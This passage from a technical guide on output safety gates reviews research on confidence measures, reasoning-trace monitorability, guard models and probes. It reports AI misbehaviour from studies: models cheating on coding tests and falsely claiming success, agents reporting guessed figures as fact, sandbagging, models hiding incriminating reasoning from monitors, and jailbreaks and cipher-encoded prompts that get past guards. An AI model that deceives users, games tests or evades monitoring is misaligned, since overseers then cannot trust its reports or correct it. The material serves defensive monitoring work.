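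Models that do return token probabilities may return too few to measure confidence. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, asked GPT-5.4 for the five most likely tokens at each step and got only one, which is not enough to estimate entropy properly. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* found that, even with reasoning off, the list of log probabilities came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format. A gate should treat an empty list as a missing measurement, because if its code averages the list to zero, the answer will look perfectly certain.

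### How well confidence finds false answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

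At an AUROC of 0.79, a random false answer looks less certain than a random true one about four times in five. A gate using this signal could still miss most false answers. If the scores of true and false answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a gate that wrongly flagged 1% of true answers would catch only about 12% of false ones, and a gate that wrongly flagged 10% would catch 44%.

False answers are usually far more common than dangerous ones, which raises the share of flags that are correct. If 10% of a service's answers were false, about a third of the flags at the looser threshold would be correct. That is enough to justify looking something up or adding a warning, but not blocking the answer.

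### The trouble with answer length

*The Illusion of Progress (2025)* compared elaborate detectors with a count of the words or tokens in the answer. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. False answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length, so length turned out to be a respectable detector. These are the average AUROCs when the models had five example answers to imitate:

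| Measure | Answers needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of the samples | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the samples | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy still beats every length measure, but on Mistral-7B its lead over average length is only two points. Perplexity does worse on that model than the length of a single answer.

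Such detectors did well in earlier work partly because of how researchers decided which answers were false. Many used ROUGE, a score of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted an answer as false if it scored below 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. A detector that responded to length would therefore agree with the labels without measuring correctness. When a language model judged correctness instead, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy dropped less, from 0.836 to 0.729.

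The language-model judge isn't perfect either, but it agreed with human graders much more closely than ROUGE did. Builders who see a high AUROC in a paper should check how the researchers labelled the answers. They should also run answer length as a baseline on their own data. A ten-sample method isn't worth the money if it barely beats that baseline.

Answer length is also a flawed signal. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts of answers that the supplied documents did not support. For Llama-2-13B, such parts appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Length had an AUROC of 0.75 overall, higher than any of the confidence measures, but within each fifth it was barely better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to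 0.57. Longer answers have more places for an error, and a gate that relied on length would mostly penalize thorough answers.

### Confidence in the first token

A single token may hold much of what ten samples reveal. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token of an answer that carries content, after skipping punctuation and openers such as "Answer:". For a question like "Who wrote Hamlet?", that token already commits the model to a name. They take the 100 likeliest candidates, rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, compute the entropy *H*, and define

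first-token confidence = 1 − *H* / log 100

The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if the 100 candidates are equally likely.

They tested first-token confidence with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions about named people, places and works. It had an average AUROC of 0.820. Semantic agreement, the share of ten samples that agreed with the answer in meaning, averaged 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. Adding semantic agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

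Gabriel and Wang also checked for the length problem. Once they controlled for whether the answer was correct, the correlation between their score and length nearly disappeared on PopQA. On TriviaQA, a small correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

The result covers short answers that a model gives from memory. The first content word of a pharmacy assistant's reply may be "Children" or "Ibuprofen", and the model's confidence in that word doesn't indicate whether the dose two sentences later is correct. The method also needs far more candidate tokens than GPT-5.4 returned to Pawar and colleagues. It's still an obvious first thing to try for a company running its own open-weight model to answer short questions.

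### When the samples agree on a false answer

Newer models often give the same wrong answer in every sample. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets covering trivia, financial knowledge, summaries of financial texts and reading amounts from handwritten cheques. The share of wrongly answered questions where all the samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 in all those cases.

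On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.624 across the seven datasets, so on several it was no better than guessing. A score based on token probabilities across the same samples did better on all seven, at 0.560 to 0.812. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers whose samples all fell into a single group were still less uncertain by this score than the typical right answer.

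Some of the failure comes from the grouping step. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two summaries that differ in one figure, or two cheque amounts that differ in one digit, can have nearly identical embeddings. When the researchers used the degree of similarity without grouping the answers, the AUROC on GPT-5.4 rose from 0.492 to 0.750 for the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 for the cheques. The grouping had evidently hidden differences between the samples. A gate that checks doses or prices should compare the numbers directly.

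Each dataset had only 30 to 200 examples, and the leading method's margin of error overlapped with at least one competitor's on every dataset. The low scores of standard semantic entropy are therefore a clearer finding than the ranking of the alternatives.

### Choosing among dozens of measures

Two large comparisons from 2026 partly conflict. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on trivia (TriviaQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). When the models answered without written reasoning, two measures of pairwise similarity among repeated answers ranked best overall. The plain probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of many methods that need several samples. The ranking combines seven metrics and comes from tests of four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

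Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 confidence measures on four tasks with three older open-weight models. The tasks were short factual answers, long factual answers, answers based on supplied documents, and questions about things that do not exist. No measure was reliable on all four. The researchers ranked the measures on each task and compared the rankings using a statistic that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model, the statistic averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks, while between models on the same task it was higher, from 0.30 to 0.71.

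A measure that won on trivia may therefore be mediocre at the job a gate actually has, and changing the task matters more than changing the model. The weakest results came from answers based on supplied documents, which is how many company chatbots work. This makes sense, because a model can be very sure of something that it remembers from training and that the documents don't say. Comparing the answer with the documents tests this directly, and confidence is at best a supplement. Agnimo and colleagues do name a few sensible starting points, including whole-answer probability where the gate can get it. They also warn against measures that score how unusual an answer's internal representation is, which ranked near the bottom most of the time. (Probes trained to recognize invented facts from a model's activations are a different method.)

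### Whether models can report their own certainty

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, but usually a weak one. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.700, well below first-token confidence. The scores varied widely between models. On TriviaQA, stated confidence scored 0.614 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B, where it slightly outperformed every other measure. Ou and colleagues also found that methods based on self-assessment worked better for Qwen models than for Llama models, and better for larger models within each family. These methods also varied less between datasets than other measures did. Stated confidence can therefore still be useful, but it needs to be tested again for each new model.

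Words are harder to interpret than numbers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychology studies to collect 115 expressions of certainty and the probabilities people attach to them. People take "toss-up" to mean 0.50, for example, and "definite" to mean 0.99. The researchers then scored the answers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 by the expressions they contained. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the scores did worse than chance because wrong answers were slightly more likely to have the more confident wording. For GPT-4o on science questions, the scores beat semantic entropy by 5.6 points of AUROC.

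Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in meaning. Models often use "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people do. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to learn how much certainty each expression should stand for, based on a model's right and wrong answers. With this adjustment, judging confidence from the wording of one answer worked about as well as methods that need several samples. A gate can learn the same adjustment from its own labelled answers. However, the user sees only the words and will read "possible" in the human sense.

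Stated confidence is least reliable when a model reports it in the middle of a calculation. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in each failed attempt without seeing the stated confidence. At that step, each model's average confidence that everything so far was correct was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Stated confidence distinguished sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's first mistakes, and at no more than 1.6% of the other three models'.

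Theron studied only problems that each model could solve but sometimes failed. Models corrected themselves more often when he replaced their stated confidence at the faulty step with 10% than when he replaced it with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. Inserting 10% after a correct step made models abandon good reasoning and lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. The models could therefore respond to low stated confidence, but they did not express it themselves when they made mistakes. All four models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and larger reasoning models may behave differently. Hesitation words in a reasoning trace are a separate signal, since the model produces them without being asked.

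### Whether confidence says anything about harm

A model that knows how to make a nerve agent may give the same correct instructions ten times, and every measure of agreement will then score them as certain. Confidence could in principle help when the harm comes from false information, and medicine is a good place to test this.

Wind and colleagues gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. The researchers measured confidence by repeating each question and checking how consistently the model picked the same option, with 100% meaning that it never changed. This is close to semantic entropy, but simpler because the options are fixed. When the models answered from memory, the averages were:

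| Answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct | 94.9% |
| Wrong | 86.8% |
| Wrong and high-risk | 87.8% |

The model's confidence was a little lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it gave some indication of correctness, but it did not separate high-risk errors from the rest. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and in two thirds of them (8.0% of all answers) the model's confidence was at least 80%. A gate that released every answer with at least 80% confidence would have released those errors.

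Good evidence made errors rarer, but confidence in the remaining ones stayed high. When clinicians supplied a short explanation written to support the correct answer, high-risk errors fell to 2.6%, but average confidence in them was still 85.4%. This is a best case because the clinicians knew the answer. With a more realistic system that searched a radiology reference site in several steps, confidence in high-risk errors rose to 93.0%, so retrieval can lead a model to the same wrong answer more consistently.

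Multiple-choice questions are an artificial test, and a model's wording may show more doubt when it writes freely. But the result agrees with Pawar and colleagues' finding that many wrong answers in free text were also the same every time.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found a much clearer link between confidence and safety. They made 1,000 attempts to get four small models to produce harmful content, using prompts designed to defeat safety training. Then they compared the average token entropy of the safe refusals with that of the harmful answers:

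| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, in which a model learns to refuse in a few standard ways. Once it begins to refuse, the next words are easy to predict. A harmful answer departs from these standard refusals, and the model's predictions spread over more tokens. The researchers used the gap to train models further, rewarding low entropy on 15,000 prompts without safety labels. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%.

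The gap in averages is large, but the individual scores overlap. Shen and colleagues report that the largest difference between recall and false positive rate at any threshold was 0.569 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.303 for Llama-3.2-3B. A gate that wrongly flagged 1% of refusals could therefore catch at most 58% of the harmful answers from the 8B model and 31% from the 3B model.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Shen and colleagues compare refusing with complying when someone makes a forbidden request, and low entropy there is mostly a sign of a well-practised refusal. In the radiology test, the questions were legitimate and only answers that chose an option were counted, so there were no refusals to detect. The harm came from mistakes the models made consistently. The measures also differ, because token entropy depends on wording, while the radiology score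 depends only on which option the model picked.

The entropy gap is of limited use to a gate. If another check has already marked a prompt as an attack, high token entropy is a reason to suspect that the model is complying, and the gate could hold the response for a guard model to read. On ordinary traffic, the same rule would hold harmless responses, because a story or a list of gift ideas also has many possible next words. Shen and colleagues' comparison doesn't include answers like these. The gap should also shrink in a model that has lost its safety training, since the explanation for the gap depends on that training. A guard model that reads the text can usually recognize a refusal without measuring entropy.

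The radiology result supports treating low confidence as a reason to look up the facts, add a warning or ask a pharmacist before the parent sees the dose, but not treating high confidence as a reason to skip those checks when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

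## Reading the model's written reasoning

Suppose a manager asks an agent for last month's sales and the sales database doesn't respond. The agent may write in its reasoning trace that it will guess the figure, then report the guess as fact. The answer alone doesn't show that the figure is a guess, but a gate that has a second model read the trace can detect it.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in which a model had to attempt programming tasks it could not complete honestly. In one trace, the model considered tampering with the clock to trick the tests and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". In another, it cheated without mentioning it and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

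### What the second model reads

A second model gets the first model's reasoning trace and a question, such as whether the first model deceived the user, and returns a verdict. The best way to check the trace depends on the question. A guard model can look for harmful plans, but detecting deception or faulty reasoning usually requires a general-purpose model that understands the task. Counting certain words may be enough to detect hesitation.

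The builder also has to decide what else to show the reader. Guan and colleagues compared three groups of readers. The first saw only the trace, the second saw only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, and the third saw everything. OpenAI generally gives its readers everything. The second group is a useful baseline because it shows how well a gate would do without the trace.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

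A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. A trace can be either one without the other.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model doing long multiplication, which may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The written reasoning is then not completely faithful, but any reader who knows the fact can still follow it.

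Monitorability also depends on the reader. A reader that knows only English can't use a faithful trace in French, and a technical argument can be too difficult for a reader in any language. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in software. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It gave the right rating to 42% of the analyses by the open model DeepSeek-14B, less than the 53% it would have scored by rating every analysis correct. Across analyses by three models, it recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. Two humans who judged the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than either agreed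 with the jury. The jury apparently had the information it needed but failed to use it.

A gate needs monitorability, which a builder can measure by comparing a reader's verdicts with known outcomes. Establishing faithfulness is much harder because doing so requires evidence about the model's internal computation.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. The hard part of designing them was knowing the right verdict for each response, and the researchers did this in three ways:

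| Type of test | How the researchers know the right verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case |
| Process | They choose problems with only a few known solution paths | A physics problem that requires one of several named theorems |
| Outcome | The result itself reveals what the model did | Passing the tests on an impossible coding task |

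The score, which Guan and colleagues call g-mean², is recall multiplied by the true negative rate (1 minus the false positive rate). Guessing by coin flip gives 0.25 and flagging everything gives 0. Unlike F1, the score doesn't change when the behaviour becomes rarer, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect precision. The gate in the million-response example would score 0.89 despite its precision of 0.9%.

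Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have behaved the same way without the change. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time when the prompt hints that D is correct. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 70.6% of the D answers. A reader that attributes at least that share of the D answers to the hint has a recall of 1. If it attributes only 50% of them to the hint, its recall is 0.50 / 0.706, or about 0.71.

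With GPT-5 Thinking as the reader, the trace alone was more informative than the actions and answers in almost every setting. Readers given all three generally did best. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor, so a company can run a smaller model on a higher reasoning setting instead of a large model on a low one. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it needs more computing. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

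Asking the model follow-up questions also improved monitoring, most when the original reasoning was short. After the model had answered, the researchers asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning trace as well. A safety gate would need the extra computation only for responses that require a closer look. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

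The readers did worst where the misbehaviour needed little thought. In one group of tests, every tool failed or essential information was missing, and the model misbehaved if it pretended to have finished. Guan and colleagues found that the reader could not detect some of these false reports from the trace, probably because a model can tell such a lie without planning it. This is a serious gap for a gate on agents, which could miss cases like the invented sales figure. OpenAI also reports very low monitorability on a test of whether models side with users in personal disputes.

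False alarms are harder to judge from these tests. The readers wrongly flagged a fair number of responses in several of the misbehaviour tests, partly because the line between trying and failing to sabotage something was unclear. The researchers did not set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on ordinary traffic. They say false alarms have not been a major problem for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but they don't report a rate.

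### Newer models may be harder to monitor

The 2025 results covered models up to GPT-5 Thinking. In 2026, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the reader had the full context.

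OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how often a model can deliberately shape its trace and so could in principle keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did this in 0.3% of traces that were 10,000 characters long. Forkast reports a rise from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The two reports may use different trace lengths, so the 0.3% figure may not be comparable with Forkast's. Forkast links Astra's less legible traces to recurrent depth, a design in which the model repeats part of its internal computation, so more of the work can happen without appearing in writing.

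OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers cases where the model reasons in its trace about how it will be graded or rewarded. The company warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

An apparent decline in monitorability can also be a measurement error. Guan and colleagues found such a case in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, but by then the model had nearly stopped sandbagging and the test was mostly measuring noise. The score is not very informative if a model rarely shows the behaviour being tested. A builder who relies on reasoning traces should rerun the tests with every new model and check that each test still contains enough cases of that behaviour.

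### Predicting an unsafe answer from the trace

If a trace showed early that an answer would be harmful, a gate could stop the model before it wrote the answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this on five small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models harmful prompts and cut the traces off after each sentence. The models then answered from each partial trace, and an automated judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

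Chan and colleagues compared a probe on the model's activations during its reasoning with several methods that try to predict the label from the prompt and the trace, including GPT-4.1-nano and classifiers trained to recognize harmful text. This table gives F1 scores with safe answers as the positive class, so the scores measure how well each method finds the refusals. The baseline guesses "safe" at random, as often as safe answers appear in the training data.

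| Model and test set | Baseline | GPT-4.1-nano | Best other text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 69.1 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 14.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 51.6 | 66.6 | 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 22.7 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
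| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 25.9 | 37.7 | 52.4 | 58.0 |

The probe has the best F1 in every row, but its lead is less secure on the two R1 models. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text classifier has a higher area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold (61.1 against the probe's 54.2). The two are about level on this measure on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The text readers did poorly because the traces gave conflicting signs of whether the model would comply. In one example, s1.1 wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions. The larger GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini also did worse than the probe.

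Human readers had the same trouble. Seven computer science graduate students judged 60 traces, and some of the students studied 100 labelled examples first. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, beat both groups. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace. One student said that studying the examples fully would have taken 20 hours.

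The probe's F1 score was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end of the trace. The initial score was already well above the baseline, so much of the information was available from the start, but Chan and colleagues judge that the probe needs about half the trace to be reliable.

These models learned to reason from mathematics and science examples and had no further safety training, so models with that training may behave differently. The tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms on ordinary requests. A gate that can wait for the answer has less need for a prediction, since it can check the answer directly.

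### How well guard models judge traces

Deciding only whether the trace itself contains harmful content is a different task for a guard model. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on it. Four small models, two of them with their refusal behaviour suppressed, responded to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, producing 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three larger models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed cases where those models could not quote valid evidence.

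The F1 scores below are for finding unsafe text. The last row gives the approximate score of a guard that flags everything, calculated from the share of unsafe items.

| Guard | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion parameters | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard, 8 billion | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
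| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Average of all 18 guards | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts and worst on traces. Part of that gap comes from the base rate, because 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 46% of the traces. Comparing traces with answers is fairer, since 45% of the answers were unsafe. Qwen3Guard scores eight points lower on traces than on answers, but YuFeng-XGuard scores only two points lower, so the choice of guard matters.

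Even YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. When attackers encoded the prompt in a cipher or a similar scheme, its F1 on traces fell to 38.9. Guards that explain their verdicts quoted passages that overlapped very little with the evidence the labelling models had chosen, so a reviewer can't rely on those quotes to find the harmful part.

Finding the harmful part of a reasoning trace requires judging individual sentences. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 wholly or partly harmful traces by four open models. Its 16 labels describe what a sentence does, such as overriding a refusal, inventing a good motive for the user or breaking a harmful task into steps. People labelled 691 sentences, and a Claude model used these as examples to label the rest.

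Simple probes separated harmful sentences from the others with an F1 above 85. When the probes had to distinguish all 16 labels, their average F1 per label fell to between 46 and 50. The best off-the-shelf language model reached 56, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset reached 64. A gate can therefore use a verdict on whether a sentence is harmful as a rough signal, but it shouldn't rely on finer distinctions, such as whether a sentence is a real warning or a disclaimer.

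Some of those distinctions depend on later sentences. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is caution if a refusal follows, but only a disclaimer if instructions follow. A gate that scores each sentence as the model writes it can't distinguish the two cases.

A gate also can't rely on a warning appearing in the trace before the harmful content. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful planning or instructions, the five preceding sentences contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying. Kakkar and colleagues included only traces with some harmful content, so their results don't show how often these methods would flag the reasoning behind acceptable answers.

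### When the trace is harmful and the answer is not

A model may think through a harmful request in detail and then refuse it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to conceal it in its reasoning trace but declines to help in its answer.

If the application shows users the trace, the gate has to withhold a flagged trace as it would any other harmful output. Otherwise the user gets the harmful instructions along with the refusal. If the trace stays hidden, the gate should normally release the refusal, since blocking it would protect nobody. The flag is still a good reason to check that none of the harmful detail got into the answer.

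The gate should give the trace more weight in cases of deception. If the trace shows that the agent invented the sales figure, the gate should hold the answer because it is false, however harmless it looks. The gate should also hold a tool call when the agent has written out a harmful plan, because the action may be irreversible.

A trace can also be full of warnings and be followed by an unsafe answer, as the s1.1 example shows, so the answer still needs to be checked.

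If a company trains its own model, using flagged traces as a training penalty is risky because the model could learn to keep the evidence out of its trace without changing its behaviour. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on traces to keep them informative, and its tests detected a loss of monitorability when researchers deliberately applied such pressure.

### Whether the reasoning affects the decision to refuse

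Much of what a model writes about refusing may have no effect on whether it refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

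Reasoning did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to comply overall, and the fourth became more likely to refuse. A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace could predict the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, but the text of that token was almost useless for predicting it.

Ri and colleagues also found that 15% to 34% of traces swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. To test whether a swing mattered, they cut the trace off once before the swing and once after it, then generated 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers.

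A gate should therefore give little weight to a sentence such as "I should not help with this". But the finding doesn't make traces useless for monitoring, because a trace can help predict the outcome without causing it. Reasoning also changed the outcome for up to 30% of prompts in one group.

Deciding to refuse is also unusually easy without written reasoning. Cheating on an impossible programming task takes several steps, and a model often has to work them out in writing. This probably explains why OpenAI's readers had high recall on such tasks but missed simple lies about failed tools. Reading the trace is most promising for agents doing complicated work and least promising for predicting whether a chatbot will refuse.

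### Whether the trace adds anything to the answer

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace may get all its useful information from other inputs, such as the final answer. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B factual questions and added a false hint that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. They then chose 22 cases, including 11 in which the hint had changed the model's answer, and gave GPT-5.4 the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 by whether the hint had changed the answer. A rule based only on the final answer was equally accurate, because the model chose the hinted option in every changed case and the correct option in all the others.

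The test can't show whether the trace would help in a harder case. OpenAI's comparison of trace readers with output-only readers is better evidence, and it suggests that the trace helps. A builder should run the same comparison on their own traffic, because reading the trace wastes money if an output-only reader does as well.

A known answer can distort such a test in another way. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Without the correct answer, the models averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the true negative rate) of 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, and identified the exact step of the first error in only 26% of faulty solutions. With the answer, their balanced accuracy rose to 0.796.

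Most of the improvement came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the readers could notice the mismatch without following the working. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer. A correct answer is usually not available in a live gate, so the lower score is the relevant one.

Accuracy varied widely between the models that read the reasoning. Anthropic's Fable 5 caught 72.6% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.844. Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

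Yeadon and colleagues also took solutions with a wrong answer and told seven of the readers that this answer was correct. Those seven flagged 39 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions than they had with no reference answer. A pharmacy gate that gave its reader an outdated dosing table as its reference could likewise pass faulty reasoning because the conclusion matched the table.

### Hesitation words as a sign of error

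Counting signs of hesitation in the trace is a way to look for errors that takes much less compute. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied words such as "wait" and "therefore", which connect one step of an argument to the next. They recorded the probability the model gave each word at the start of every new paragraph in a trace, then averaged these probabilities separately for traces that ended in right and wrong answers.

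| Model and word | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Therefore" | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| QwQ-32B, "Alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| QwQ-32B, "Therefore" | 7.6% | 3.6% |

The pattern was similar in versions of the DeepSeek model with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but it varied with the training method. For example, the word "The" was more likely to appear in right answers from the DeepSeek model but in wrong answers from QwQ. A word list from one model family may therefore not work on another.

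"Wait" also appears in plenty of correct traces, and a simple count of the word treats every use as a sign of doubt. Hwang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer often jumps suddenly during the reasoning. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea or a correction, while after it the model is usually rechecking an answer it has already reached.

These differences between averages don't show how many errors a gate would catch at a given false positive rate. Hard questions probably lead to both more hesitation and more errors, so the count may partly measure difficulty. It can still help decide which answers deserve a second check, but it doesn't indicate whether an answer is harmful. Transition words were among the irrelevant cues that misled the students in Chan and colleagues' study.

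### When only a summary is available

Most customers of the large providers receive only a summary of the trace, so they can't use these methods as the researchers did. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Counting hesitation words in a summary is therefore pointless. A summary may also omit the one sentence showing that the model made something up.

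There is little evidence on how well a model's reasoning can be monitored when only summaries of it are available. Guan and colleagues left the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 series out of their comparison for this reason, and Li and colleagues tested only raw traces and activations. Yeadon and colleagues cite an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the usefulness of summaries and traces for predicting correct answers depended heavily on how strong the reader was and whether it saw the prompt.

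Follow-up questions only partly substitute for reading the trace. In OpenAI's tests, they helped less when the reader saw the model's reply but not the new trace, because the models' replies contained fewer admissions than their reasoning did. A customer can still give the reader the summary along with the prompt, the actions and the answer, and an incriminating summary is a good reason to hold the response. A summary with nothing incriminating in it is only weak evidence that the response is safe.

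## Reading the model's internal activations with probes

A gate can also use a probe, a small classifier that turns the answering model's activations into a score. Probes add very little compute to running a model, and a good one catches known attacks about as well as a small guard model. They do much worse on text that differs from their training examples, and a builder can't use them without access to the model's internals.

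### From activations to a score

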